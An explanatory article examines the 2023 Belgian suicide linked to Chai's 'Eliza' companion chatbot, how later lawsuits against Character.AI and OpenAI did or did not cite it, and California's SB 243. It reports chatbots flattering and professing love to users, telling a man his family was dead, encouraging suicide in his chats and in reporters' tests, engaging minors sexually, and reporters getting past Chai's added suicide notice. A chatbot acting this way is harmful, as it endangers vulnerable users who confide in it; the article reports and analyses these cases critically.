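# The 2023 Belgian Chai chatbot suicide case in later companion chatbot lawsuits and laws

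## What happened in the Belgian case, and what kind of precedent could it be?

In early 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties killed himself after six weeks of conversation with "Eliza", a chatbot on the smartphone app Chai. The Belgian newspaper La Libre made his death public on 28 March 2023 in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023), which drew on his saved chat logs and an interview with his widow. Chai Research, the Californian start-up that runs the app, offers companion chatbots, which are built or marketed to keep up a personal relationship with their user over many conversations.

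The death was one of the earliest that journalists linked to a chatbot. It has since come up repeatedly in discussions of Sewell Setzer, an American teenager whose mother sued over his death, and of SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots. Its value as a precedent depends on what anyone established about it at the time, which was less than the headlines suggested.

### Six weeks of conversation

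La Libre called the couple "Pierre" and "Claire" because Claire wanted to protect their two young children. Pierre was a health researcher who had started a doctorate with his employer's encouragement. Claire said all went well until about two years before his death, when he lost enthusiasm for his thesis and began reading everything he could find about climate change. He came to think that no human solution was left and put his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence. He withdrew from his family and became very religious. During a bad spell about a year before his death, long before he found the app, Claire pushed him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or to prescribe anything.

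When Pierre began talking to Eliza, he told Claire it was a chatbot from an American start-up, and she thought little of it. Soon he was typing to it morning and evening. Claire compared it to a drug. She and her family read the conversations only after he died.

La Libre reported that the exchanges began with overpopulation, the limits of growth and what technology might do about them, and that the chatbot almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning. Later the exchanges grew strange, and when Pierre worried about his wife and children, the chatbot replied that they were dead. It told him "I feel that you love me more than her" and promised that the two of them would live together "as one person, in paradise". Claire said that Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity. In the last exchange that La Libre printed, the chatbot asked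 why, if he wanted to die, he had not done it sooner, and whether he still wanted to join it. Pierre said he did and asked it to hug him, and it replied "Certainly."

Claire told the newspaper that her husband would still be alive if not for Eliza. A psychiatrist Pierre had occasionally seen thought so too.

Some retellings make stronger claims than the original report. *We will live as one in heaven*, an early English account from the Belgian news agency Belga, describes the chatbot as failing to dissuade Pierre. Euronews' *AI chatbot blamed for 'encouraging' young father to take his own life* (2023) describes it as encouraging him to act. The published chat lines do go further than a failure to dissuade, since an invitation to "join" a chatbot is hard to read innocently when a man has been talking of sacrifice. But the order of the lines affects their meaning, and it has changed in the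 retelling. La Libre placed the line about paradise shortly after a question about whom Pierre loved more, while The Markup's *In AI We (Don’t) Trust* presents it as the chatbot's answer to his suicidal thoughts. Without the full logs, no outsider can check which reading is fair.

### Eliza, ELIZA and ChatGPT

Early coverage also named the wrong technology. La Libre's first version described Eliza as using ChatGPT technology, and The Brussels Times reported in a headline that the man had died after "exchanges with ChatGPT". On 29 March, The Brussels Times corrected its article to remove the statement that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had developed the chatbot's technology. Eliza's model was based on GPT-J, an open-source language model released by a separate organisation, EleutherAI. The mistake persists in *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice*, an entry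 in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The entry names GPT-J in its machine-written summary but calls the system "ChatGPT-based" a few lines down.

Chai's founders, William Beauchamp and Thomas Rialan, said in Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) that they had trained EleutherAI's GPT-J further over several rounds, partly on human feedback about its replies. Rialan said it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. He meant to be fair to a supplier, but he was also acknowledging that Chai made the design choices.

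The persona's name also invites confusion with ELIZA, in capitals, the program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum presented at MIT in 1966. ELIZA looked for a keyword in the user's text and repeated it in a phrase or question. When that failed, as 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect* explains, it used stock prompts such as "please go on". People confided in it anyway. Spichak, the co-founder of an online therapy clinic, recounts that Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to attribute understanding and feeling to a program that converses. Weizenbaum produced it with a few simple rules, whereas Chai had a far more fluent model and wanted users to become attached to it. Beauchamp described the product to Vice as a "model that they can love".

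### What the record consists of

Nearly everything known about Pierre comes from one interview and one set of chat logs. La Libre's journalists read the conversations themselves, so Landymore somewhat understated the evidence when he warned in *Widow Says Man Died by Suicide After Talking to AI Chatbot* that it was mostly the widow's word. He also cautioned, more convincingly, that grieving people look for a cause and may not know how unwell the person was.

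The people who supported the account were also close to one another. Mieke De Ketelaere, who teaches the ethical and legal side of AI at Vlerick Business School, put Claire in touch with La Libre and was present at the interview. She then gave the newspaper her own reading of the case, published as *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023). Less than three weeks later, she asked a regulator to act against Chai. Her support is therefore not independent confirmation of the story, though none of this makes the story false.

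Other journalists tried to get that confirmation and failed. The Flemish public broadcaster VRT and the magazine Knack had known of the case for weeks before La Libre published. In Verheyden (2023), *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide*, VRT's technology specialist wrote that his newsroom had asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had had psychological problems before he found Eliza, whether he might have been psychotic, and whether he was on medication. The intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive and sensational, and VRT did not take part in the interview. Verheyden concluded that a direct link between the conversations and the death remained difficult to prove, and that the excerpt showed at most that the chatbot had not stopped him.

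The public record does not include Pierre's real name, medical history, complete chat logs or date of death. AI Incident Database's *Incident 505* gives the date 27 March 2023, but that cannot be when he died, since Claire had by then been a widow for some weeks. It is also unclear which Eliza Pierre was using. Vice found that the app's default chatbot had that name, but that a search for "Eliza" also brought up several user-made personas with different personalities. De Ketelaere suspected that developers in Chai's user community had fed human dialogue into the one Pierre talked to. If she was right, Chai would share responsibility for the persona with an unknown hobbyist, which it would not if Pierre had used the default.

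### Chai's response and the tests

For *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), reporters at the Flemish newspaper De Standaard tested the app by creating a persona called "Shirley" and posing as a depressed user. The chatbot tried a few times to cheer them up, then moved to encouraging suicide. "If you want to die, go ahead," it wrote. The app showed no warning or helpline. The reporters sent Rialan a screenshot, and he answered that the bots were meant as friends and that Chai was a very small team working hard on safety. A few days later he sent back a screenshot of a new notice that would direct users to an aid organisation if suicide came up.

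Chai announced the same change to La Libre, and The Markup gives the wording: "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help." Beauchamp told Vice that the team had "worked around the clock" to add the feature once it heard of the death. He supplied a picture in which a chatbot called Emiko answered a question about suicide by giving a hotline. Vice then tried the app and still got detailed and dangerous information about suicide.

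Vice's reporters asked explicitly for help in dying, so their test showed that the new safeguard was easy to get past. De Standaard's reporters mostly complained of feeling low, and the chatbot itself suggested suicide. That is closer to what Claire alleged, though the test came before the fix and used a persona the reporters had set up themselves. The two tests don't show what happened to Pierre, but they do show that in March 2023 the product was easily capable of the behavior he reportedly experienced, and that a notice under the message box did not prevent it.

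### Regulators and courts

Two formal steps followed in Belgium, neither taken by the widow. On 15 April 2023 Dewitte and De Ketelaere (2023), in *Complaint against Chai Research Corp*, asked the Belgian data protection authority to investigate the company, restrict its processing of personal data and fine it. This complaint went to a regulator and did not open a lawsuit, unlike a complaint in an American court, which opens a case by setting out allegations not yet proved. Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven who is no relation of the pseudonymous Pierre, and De Ketelaere argued that Chai had never properly assessed its chatbots' risks, as they said European data protection law required. They cited the suicide as one sign of this and, relying on Vice's test, called Chai's fix "apparently ineffective". They also cited an October 2022 interview in which Rialan described the app's audience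 as "mostly teenagers", although the app stores restricted it to users aged 17 and over.

The second filing, SAICC's *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023), went to the Belgian economy ministry on 3 June and relied on product safety law. Belgian producers must ensure reasonable safety under normal or "reasonably foreseeable" conditions of use, and SAICC argued that a product sold as a friend, and open in practice to minors and emotionally unstable people, did not meet that standard. SAICC's *About us* lists Dewitte and De Ketelaere as members. In *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, Dewitte explained that they picked Chai over its competitors because it rewarded outside developers for making chatbots engaging and left safety partly to those developers.

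No published decision on either filing has come to light, nor has any lawsuit, prosecution or inquest over the death, though any of these may exist. The seven press reports in the AI Incident Database mention no court case, but they date from the first days of coverage, almost certainly too early to report one. Because the man's name was withheld, a Belgian prosecutor's office could also hold a file that nobody outside has connected to the story. The nearest thing to an official finding about Chai comes from Australia, where the online safety regulator eSafety later reported that the company was not checking outputs across all its relevant models for harmful material, including material on self-harm. That finding concerns Chai's safeguards in general and does not establish what caused the death in Belgium.

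### "A grave precedent"

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, spoke with the family the week before the story appeared. He called the death "a grave precedent that must be taken very seriously", in Belga's translation. According to La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023), he wanted to clearly identify the responsibilities behind such an event, and he insisted that using a technology could not free "content publishers" from their responsibility. He also set up a working group to propose changes to the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft.

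Michel was using "precedent" in the everyday sense of an earlier event that one can point to. In law, a precedent is an earlier court decision that guides or binds later courts, and no court was known to have ruled in this case. Even a Belgian judgment against Chai would not have bound a court in the United States. In his statement, Michel was asking for somebody to work out who was responsible, so he did not treat that question as settled.

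An event that never reached a judge can still be useful to lawmakers, company executives and plaintiffs, though the standard of proof differs for each.

Lawmakers can use the Belgian case as an illustration. A legislator who wants to regulate companion chatbots has to persuade colleagues that the danger is real, and a death reported in the newspapers does that quickly. Rules of evidence don't apply, and the legislator need not show that the chatbot caused the death, only that the story is credible enough to justify a precaution. But any mistakes in a news report can be repeated in speeches and briefings, because nobody has to test the report first.

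For companies, the event can count as notice, which is evidence that a company knew, or should have known, of a danger before the harm occurred. In a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people. Courts deciding whether such a duty exists, and how far it reaches, often consider foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable company could have expected this kind of harm. A press report can help show this even if part of it is wrong, because it is evidence of what the company had been warned about. Beauchamp's remarks to Vice show that Chai knew of the reported death by the time he made them. For any other company, a lawyer would have to argue that a well-publicised death involving a competitor's product should have alerted it to the danger. The report can serve as notice only for later harm.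 A claim over Pierre's own death would have needed one of the few older warnings, such as a case De Standaard recalled in which a journalist got a chatbot on Replika, a rival app, to advise him to kill himself.

The case would be hardest to use at trial as evidence of a similar incident. American courts generally require the party offering such evidence to show that the earlier event was substantially similar to the one in dispute, though they tend to require less similarity when the evidence is offered only to prove notice. A later companion chatbot case resembles Pierre's if the persona professed love, spoke of being together after death and carried on when the user mentioned suicide. It differs if the user was a child, or if a different company had built a different model. A claimant must also prove causation, meaning that the company's conduct led to the harm. A defendant's lawyer would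 point to the year-old emergency department visit, the missing medical history and the unpublished logs, and would want to question Claire under her real name. Even if she persuaded a jury that the chatbot caused her husband's death, a later claimant would still have to prove causation in their own case.

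## Did the lawsuits over later deaths cite the Belgian case?

The best-known lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), did not cite the Belgian case. Megan Garcia, of Orlando, Florida, filed it on 22 October 2024 against the company behind Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Her son Sewell Setzer had killed himself that February, aged 14. The 93-page original complaint does not mention the Belgian case or Chai. This is surprising at first, because the two cases have a lot in common and Garcia's lawyers needed to show that the defendants knew of the danger.

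### What Garcia alleged

Garcia's suit survived most of a motion to dismiss in May 2025 and later settled, so no jury tested her account. She alleged that Sewell began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, just after his fourteenth birthday. By May or June he was spending much more time alone in his bedroom and had quit a school basketball team. When his parents took his phone, he tried to sneak it back or looked for an old device to use instead. Late that year he began paying the app's $9.99 monthly fee with a card meant for snacks. A therapist saw him five times in November and December, diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, and recommended less time on social media. The therapist did not know about the app, and his parents thought such products were a kind of game.

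Most of his conversations were with chatbots named after characters from *Game of Thrones*, and he fell in love with one called "Daenerys". It told him it loved him and wanted to be with him, and it engaged in sexual role-play with him, although he had mentioned his age in his chats. After he told it he was thinking of suicide, it kept bringing the subject up. It asked whether he had a plan, and when he voiced doubts it replied that they were no reason not to go ahead. In late February 2024 his parents took his phone away after trouble at school. He wrote in his journal that he would do anything to be with "Dany" again. On 28 February he found the phone and told the chatbot he was coming home. It encouraged him, and he died that evening.

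Garcia's account closely resembles that of Pierre's last weeks, but her evidence is much stronger. She named herself and her son, quoted a police report, and attached a transcript of one of his conversations with "Daenerys".

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company Alphabet. Both founders had worked at Google before starting the company. In August 2024 Google hired them back and licensed the company's language model in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Garcia argued that Google had in effect co-created the app. Her eleven counts include wrongful death, negligence, intentional infliction of emotional distress and breaches of Florida's consumer protection law.

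The case centres on product liability. Garcia argued that the app was defectively designed and that the company failed to warn children and parents about it. Strict product liability does not require proving carelessness, but her negligence counts depend on what the company knew or should have known. She also alleged that Character.AI owed minors a "heightened duty of care" because it had aimed its product at them and because adolescents' brains are still developing.

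### How her lawyers tried to prove knowledge

The complaint's mentions of "Eliza" refer to ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, not to the Chai persona. The lawyers describe the program, explain the ELIZA effect and accuse the defendants of exploiting it. In one passage they spell the term "Eliza effect", with the same capitalization as the persona's name.

The plaintiffs write that ELIZA convinced many people it was a human psychotherapist. This fits their allegation that Character.AI's chatbots insisted they were real people, but it understates the ELIZA effect, which also affects people who know they are typing to a program. Pierre knew he was, so the Belgian case would have been a good example.

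They cited the founders' years at Google as proof of knowledge. De Freitas had built a chatbot called Meena there, and Google reportedly refused to launch it because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. He and Shazeer then tried to get their technology into Google Assistant, and Google declined again. Garcia alleged that they left in November 2021 to get around these principles. She alleged this "upon information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove.

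The lawyers also cited a research paper on LaMDA, a later Google chatbot model, in which both founders and their co-authors acknowledge that people extend social expectations to software that behaves like a person, even when they know it is not one. The cited item most closely related to suicide is Shazeer's 2022 remark to The Washington Post that someone training a therapist would want "a bot that acts suicidal". He was describing a legitimate use, so the remark proves little beyond the fact that he had thought about chatbots in connection with suicide.

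This evidence makes a decent case that the founders had heard safety objections and knew that users could become attached, but a much weaker case that anybody had warned them a user might die. The Belgian case could have helped with the second point, since La Libre published its story 17 days before Sewell is said to have opened the app and eleven months before his death. The lawyers would still have had to connect the story to Character.AI, but they did that with plenty of other public material.

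### The report in the footnotes

One of the complaint's main sources does discuss the Belgian death. In *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2023) argued that companies design chatbots to seem human because this wins users' trust and attention. He mentioned the Belgian case three times, relying on Vice each time. He first included it in a list of alarming incidents, along with the case of a 19-year-old who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II and whose Replika chatbot agreed that it would be united with him in death. He mentioned it again in a list of AI developers. Later he compared Eliza's language with that of an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had declared its love to a journalist and told him he was unhappy in his marriage. He added that Chai's chatbots lacked the safeguards that Microsoft and Google were working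 on.

Garcia's lawyers cited this report six times, but never for the Belgian case. They took from it, among other things, the phrase "counterfeit people", a distinction between low-risk and high-risk humanlike design, and a description of Character.AI's service. Their sentence about the app's "numerous pre-trained A.I. characters" follows Claypool's entry on Character.AI almost word for word. The next entry in his list, on EleutherAI, mentions GPT-J, Chai and "the Belgian suicide victim", so whoever drafted the lawyers' sentence probably had the Belgian case in front of them.

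The lawyers also turned Claypool's claims about businesses into claims about the defendants. He wrote that businesses in general were fully aware of this technology's influence on consumers, and the complaint replaced the businesses with "Defendants" in square brackets. He cited market research showing that companies had experimented with humanlike design for years, and the lawyers added the words "such as and including Character.AI". He had described most of that research as older than ChatGPT and similar systems, so it is weak evidence about a company that launched its product in September 2022. To use the Belgian death against the defendants, the lawyers would have had to stretch the evidence in the same way, because that death also involved another company's product.

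The Garcia complaint is linked to the Belgian case only weakly and indirectly. A judge or defence lawyer who followed its footnotes would find the story in a cited report. But citing a report does not turn everything in it into an allegation, and the defendants never had to answer anything about Belgium.

The Belgian case's absence from the complaint doesn't mean the lawyers considered and rejected it, since they also left out better material from the same report. Claypool noted that Google's own safety experts had reportedly warned its executives in December 2022 about users becoming emotionally attached to chatbots, at a risk to their "health and well-being". He also quoted Eugenia Kuyda, who runs the company behind Replika, worrying that people "on the edge" might come to her app and harm themselves. The complaint doesn't mention the warning to Google's executives, which would have been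 more useful against Google than the Belgian case. The lawyers may have used the report only for its argument about design and not for its examples.

### The complaints that followed

Garcia's lawyers, from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a second suit in Texas on 9 December 2024. *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) concerns two living children, aged 17 and 11. The lawyers alleged that the app exposed the younger child to sexual material for almost two years, and that a chatbot told the older one that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

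The Texas complaint has two separate sections on what the defendants knew, and neither mentions the Belgian case or Chai. The name "ELIZA" again refers to the 1960s program. The lawyers went further into Google's history, describing researchers who left or lost their jobs after criticising its language models. They also relied on the Garcia suit. Character.AI had introduced new safeguards for minors on the day Garcia filed, and the lawyers argued that it could have done so earlier. They could now point to an American death involving the same company, so they had less need to cite the Belgian case.

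The Belgian story would have been an obvious source for one of the lawyers' arguments. They alleged that Google knew of the app's foreseeable harms by the spring of 2023, and that reporting on the legal risks had already begun. They cited a Futurism article of 10 April 2023 about users getting Character.AI's chatbots to "talk dirty", and a Verge article from May 2024, which is too late to show what anyone knew a year before. Futurism had also published Landymore's piece on the Belgian death that spring. The lawyers chose the article about the company they were suing, although it concerned a much milder problem. The Belgian case might still appear elsewhere in the 126-page filing, for instance in a short section on suicide, which has not been checked.

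In *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the maker of ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, in San Francisco over the death of their son Adam, who killed himself in April 2025 at 16. They alleged that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and that within months it had become his closest confidant. In their view, OpenAI had given it companion features, including a memory for personal details and a tendency to affirm whatever the user felt.

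The Raines rely on OpenAI's internal decisions and monitoring to show that it knew of the risk. They alleged that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation". They also alleged that in February 2025 it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content, and that Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day to more than 300 while OpenAI's own systems tracked his decline. If they could prove this, they would have little need for a newspaper story about another company. The opening pages of their amended complaint, which set out this theory, do not mention the Belgian case or Chai. The rest of the complaint has not been checked.

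The same is true of several other filings, any of which may cite the case: the amended complaints in Garcia's suit; the complaint over the death of Juliana Peralta, a Colorado girl who had used Character.AI; the other suits against OpenAI in 2025 and 2026; the suits by state attorneys general; and the complaints about companion apps to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

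### Why leave it out?

Journalists compared Pierre's and Sewell's deaths within days of Garcia's filing, but Garcia did not make the comparison in her original complaint. None of her lawyers is known to have explained why, so any account of their reasons is inference.

The simplest explanation is that Chai is a different company from Character.AI. A death involving Chai's app is not direct evidence that Character.AI's design was defective, and Garcia could already use the founders' own careers to argue that Character.AI knew or should have known of the risks.

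Pierre's age was probably a bigger problem. Garcia built her case around children, citing their developing brains, the app's former age rating of 12 and over, and laws against the sexual solicitation of minors. She listed safer designs that she said the company could have chosen, and the first was restricting the app to adults. A grown man's death after using a similar product complicates that argument, since it suggests that an adults-only app might still be dangerous.

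A foreign newspaper report about a man with no public name would be weak evidence at trial, but that only partly explains why Garcia's lawyers left Pierre's death out of their complaint. A complaint doesn't have to meet the standards of a trial, and they cited many press articles in theirs, including foreign ones. One was a Euronews article on a British police investigation into an assault in a virtual reality game, which has less to do with a companion chatbot than Pierre's death does.

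Publicity about the Belgian case could also have hurt Garcia's case. She claimed that the app's dangers were "unknown to everyone but Defendants", and that she would have kept Sewell away from it if the company had warned her. The more her lawyers stressed that the world's press had covered a chatbot death in March 2023, the more easily the defence could have answered that parents could have read about it too. Her lawyers already ran this risk by citing public warnings from regulators and 54 attorneys general, but a parent is more likely to miss a general warning about AI than a headline about a suicide.

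Lawyers suing OpenAI also risk repeating the early mistake of attributing the Belgian case to ChatGPT, which the company could easily correct.

None of these reasons would have stopped Garcia's lawyers from using the Belgian case later. Each side can demand the other's documents during discovery, the stage that follows a complaint. An internal message showing that someone at Character.AI had read about Pierre and worried about their own users would have been far better evidence of notice than the article in La Libre. Garcia's case settled, so no jury in it would see such a message, if one exists.

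## How did the case enter California's SB 243 and other chatbot laws?

The Belgian case reached American lawmakers through bill analyses, which legislative staff write to explain a bill before a vote and which are not part of the law. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 243* (2025) lists ten analyses of SB 243, state senator Steve Padilla's companion chatbot bill. At least four describe Pierre's death, all from the Assembly (the lower house) between July and September 2025.

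### One consultant's retelling

John Bennett, a consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, prepared three of the four. In *SB 243* (2025), he briefed the full Assembly on the 3 July version of the bill. He described a Texas teenager whose chatbot had allegedly encouraged self-harm, then the deaths of the Belgian man, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. He wrote that the Belgian, a father of two who was anxious about the climate, had sought refuge in a chatbot called Eliza and "eventually came to believe that Eliza was a real person". He did not name Chai. He introduced Setzer's death as "a similar case" but did not explain what made it similar to the Belgian's.

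Bennett's footnote credits a single article in The Brussels Times. That article mentions the man's age, his children, his climate anxiety and the six weeks of chats, and it doesn't name Chai either. But it doesn't include the line "I feel that you love me more than her" or the three paragraphs Bennett quoted about the man's decline. Those paragraphs match the Euronews report word for word and call the man "Pierre", a name Bennett had not introduced. Unless The Brussels Times once ran the same text, Bennett copied from Euronews, which does name Chai, and credited the wrong outlet.

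Bennett was careless with other sources too. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025) quoted the Associated Press and The New York Times on Sewell's death, with a footnote for each. Bennett combined the two passages and credited both to the Times. He also dated an NPR story to December 2025, months after his analysis.

Euronews reported that Pierre came to see Eliza as "a sentient being". Bennett changed the meaning when he paraphrased this as a real person, since Pierre knew that Eliza was a chatbot. Bennett's version happens to suit the bill better, because one of the bill's main requirements was a reminder that the chatbot is not human.

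A week after Bennett's first analysis, staff of the Assembly Committee on Judiciary reduced Pierre's story to one sentence in *SB 243* (2025), writing that Eliza "persuaded him to sacrifice himself for the planet". In Euronews' account, Pierre proposed the sacrifice and the chatbot then encouraged him. The word "persuaded" implies that the idea came from the chatbot and that the chatbot caused his death, though nobody had established causation.

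The passage on the Belgian case seems to have first appeared in Bennett's analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 243* (2025), although his opening synopsis mentions only the two American cases. The committee heard the bill on 8 July. The Senate committee's April analysis covers only Sewell and the Texas teenager. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 243* (2025) and the final Senate analysis, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), both omit the Belgian case. Three other Senate analyses from April and May may have mentioned it before Bennett did.

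Padilla did not rely on the Belgian case. His statement, which appears in all seven analyses discussed here, cites the "teenager in Florida" and warns about chatbots' interactions with minors. StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI ‘companion’ chatbots* (2025) shows Megan Garcia, Sewell's mother, beside him at a press conference on 8 July. She also testified for the bill before the privacy committee. Garcia was far more useful to the campaign than the anonymous Belgian widow because she was American, publicly named and able to answer questions. In late August, Senator Padilla's office (2025) sent colleagues a letter focused on Adam Raine, a Californian.

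### From the July bill to the law

Amendments cut SB 243 back considerably six days before the Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. This is wider than the usual meaning because it depends on what the chatbot can do, not how a company built or marketed it, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT can qualify. The law exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, as well as some video game characters and smart speakers.

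| Subject | Bill of 3 July | Law of 13 October |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the chatbot is not human | To every user, at the start and every three hours | To any user if a reasonable person would be misled; always to known minors, with a reminder to take a break every three hours |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services | A protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, including the same referral |
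| Engagement | Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use | No rule |
| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to stop the chatbot showing known minors explicit images or telling them to have sex |
| Annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | From July 2027: how often the operator referred users to crisis services, and what its protocols are |
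| Independent audits | Regular, with a public summary | No rule |

Two provisions remained unchanged. Operators must warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and a private right of action lets injured people, not only the state, sue under the law.

The new suicide protocol is arguably stronger than the old one, because it covers the chatbot's own output as well as the response to a distressed user. The reporting rule is weaker, because the July bill would have made companies count how often their chatbots raised suicide first, as De Standaard's reporters had seen Chai's app do in 2023. Under the enacted law, a company can report its crisis referrals without revealing whether its chatbot raised suicide first in any of those conversations.

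The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support for the amended bill, calling it "little more than value signaling" in a letter quoted in Bennett's revised *SB 243* (2025). The group objected that the rules for minors applied only when a company knew a user's age, which companies could easily avoid learning. It also objected that reporting would not begin until 2027. The American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had backed the bill earlier, but neither is on the Senate's final list of supporters.

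### The trade groups' objections

A coalition led by the trade group TechNet objected mainly to the definition of a companion chatbot, arguing that general-purpose models were much less likely to make users think they were talking to a person. In a statement before the July hearing, another member, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned that tools for tutoring or mock interviews could count as companions (CCIA, 2025).

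Bennett replied in July that the bill was about emotional dependence, not about mistaking a chatbot for a human, and pointed to a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT. He argued that a mock interview would not normally meet "social needs", because the term meant belonging in the sense used by the psychologist Abraham Maslow. His reading is sensible, but the law doesn't define the term, and a court could read "capable of meeting a user's social needs" more broadly.

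Pierre appears to have grown attached to Eliza while knowing it was a chatbot, which is why the trade groups' focus on confusion was too narrow. Bennett weakened his argument by writing that Pierre took Eliza for a real person, because that made the case an example of the confusion the trade groups were willing to discuss. The final law reflects both positions. It keeps the wide definition but makes the general disclosure rule depend on whether a reasonable person would be misled.

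The coalition also said audits and annual reports would cost a lot and do little for safety. Bennett answered that large developers already detected suicidal messages and so probably counted them. Bennett also said outside audits stopped companies from "grading their own homework". The coalition won on audits and partly on reporting.

TechNet failed to remove the private right of action, which lets individuals sue. It wanted only the state attorney general to enforce the law, arguing that a glitch that delayed one reminder could otherwise lead to a lawsuit. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff replied that a claimant must have suffered an "injury in fact", meaning concrete harm, so a missed notification alone would not be enough. Their examples of possible injuries included self-harm and a worsened mental health condition.

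The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill on free speech grounds. It doubted that the state could stop adults from using chatbots with unpredictable rewards, and it found the suicide protocol requirement too vague for a company to know when it had complied. The September amendments removed the rule on rewards but left the protocol requirement vague, since the law still lists the referral as only one part of what a protocol must include.

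### How the law would treat a user like Pierre

SB 243 applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to a user in California. It would bind the operator of an app like Chai if, for example, a man in his thirties in California talked to the chatbot every morning and evening for six weeks and told it he was thinking of suicide. The law probably would not have protected Pierre himself, who was in Belgium, even though Chai is a Californian company.

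The suicide protocol, which covers users of all ages, would help Pierre most. An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains one. The operator would need a way to prevent replies like the one Pierre reportedly received, which asked why he had not acted sooner, and would have to refer him to a crisis service once he expressed suicidal thoughts. The notice Chai added in 2023 might have satisfied the referral requirement, but Vice's test suggests that Chai was still far from preventing harmful replies.

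The law does not, however, require the operator to end the conversation or alert another person. Bennett had written that the July bill required "immediate interruption of the interaction", but none of the provisions he listed required this. The law also does not define suicidal ideation. Pierre reportedly offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save humanity, and a filter for ordinary statements of suicidal intent could miss that. The law would also have little bearing on what a chatbot said in the weeks before any talk of suicide, such as telling a man that his wife and children were dead or that he loved it more than his wife.

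The disclosure rule would probably not help him either. If the app presents itself as a chatbot service, a reasonable person would not think a human was typing the replies. The July bill would have given him a reminder anyway, at the start of each interaction and every three hours during long ones, but it is doubtful that this would do much for somebody who already knows. The abandoned rule on engagement might have mattered more, since it would have required the operator to take reasonable steps to avoid encouraging him to use the app more.

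Under SB 243, only users the operator knows are minors receive the automatic disclosure that they are talking to an AI, the break reminders and the protection from sexual content. An adult would see the general warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which doesn't address the risk to adults.

If the man could prove that the operator broke the law and injured him as a result, he could seek a court order, his legal costs, and the greater of his actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law does not specify whether a widow could sue over her husband's death, but it leaves other claims, such as negligence, in place.

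### California's later bills

Padilla put forward two more bills in 2026, both about children. SB 300 would require operators to prevent sexually explicit exchanges with minors, while SB 243 requires only reasonable measures to do so. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026) discusses the Texas teenager and Adam Raine but not the Belgian case. The bill passed the Senate 38 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026).

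SB 1119 is much broader. It followed Newsom's 2025 veto of AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. Newsom feared that AB 1064 would amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors. SB 1119 would instead require risk assessments, parental controls, and default time limits, and companies would have to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of substantial risk. It would also bring back independent audits and stop chatbots from telling children that they are conscious or human. TechNet objected that companies were still implementing SB 243 and would have to follow two overlapping sets of rules.

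*SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists deaths and violence linked to chatbots, including attacks in Finland and Canada, but not the Belgian death. The committee had published Bennett's account a year earlier, but a different consultant prepared this analysis and limited the list to teenagers and young adults. The analysis mentions Chai only in a footnote, as one of the companies that 42 state attorneys general wrote to in December 2025.

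Pierre's age probably explains the omission and would also have excluded him from the bill's protections. Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, asked the legislature to extend them to all users. SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and reached the Assembly committee on 1 July 2026. No final outcome was found for it or for SB 300.

### New York and other states

New York's S-3008C, enacted in 2025 before SB 243, has similar rules on transparency and safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. In 2026 New York passed S 9051, which builds on the language of California's vetoed AB 1064. These laws address some of the dangers that the Belgian case raised, but no official New York document is known to cite the case.

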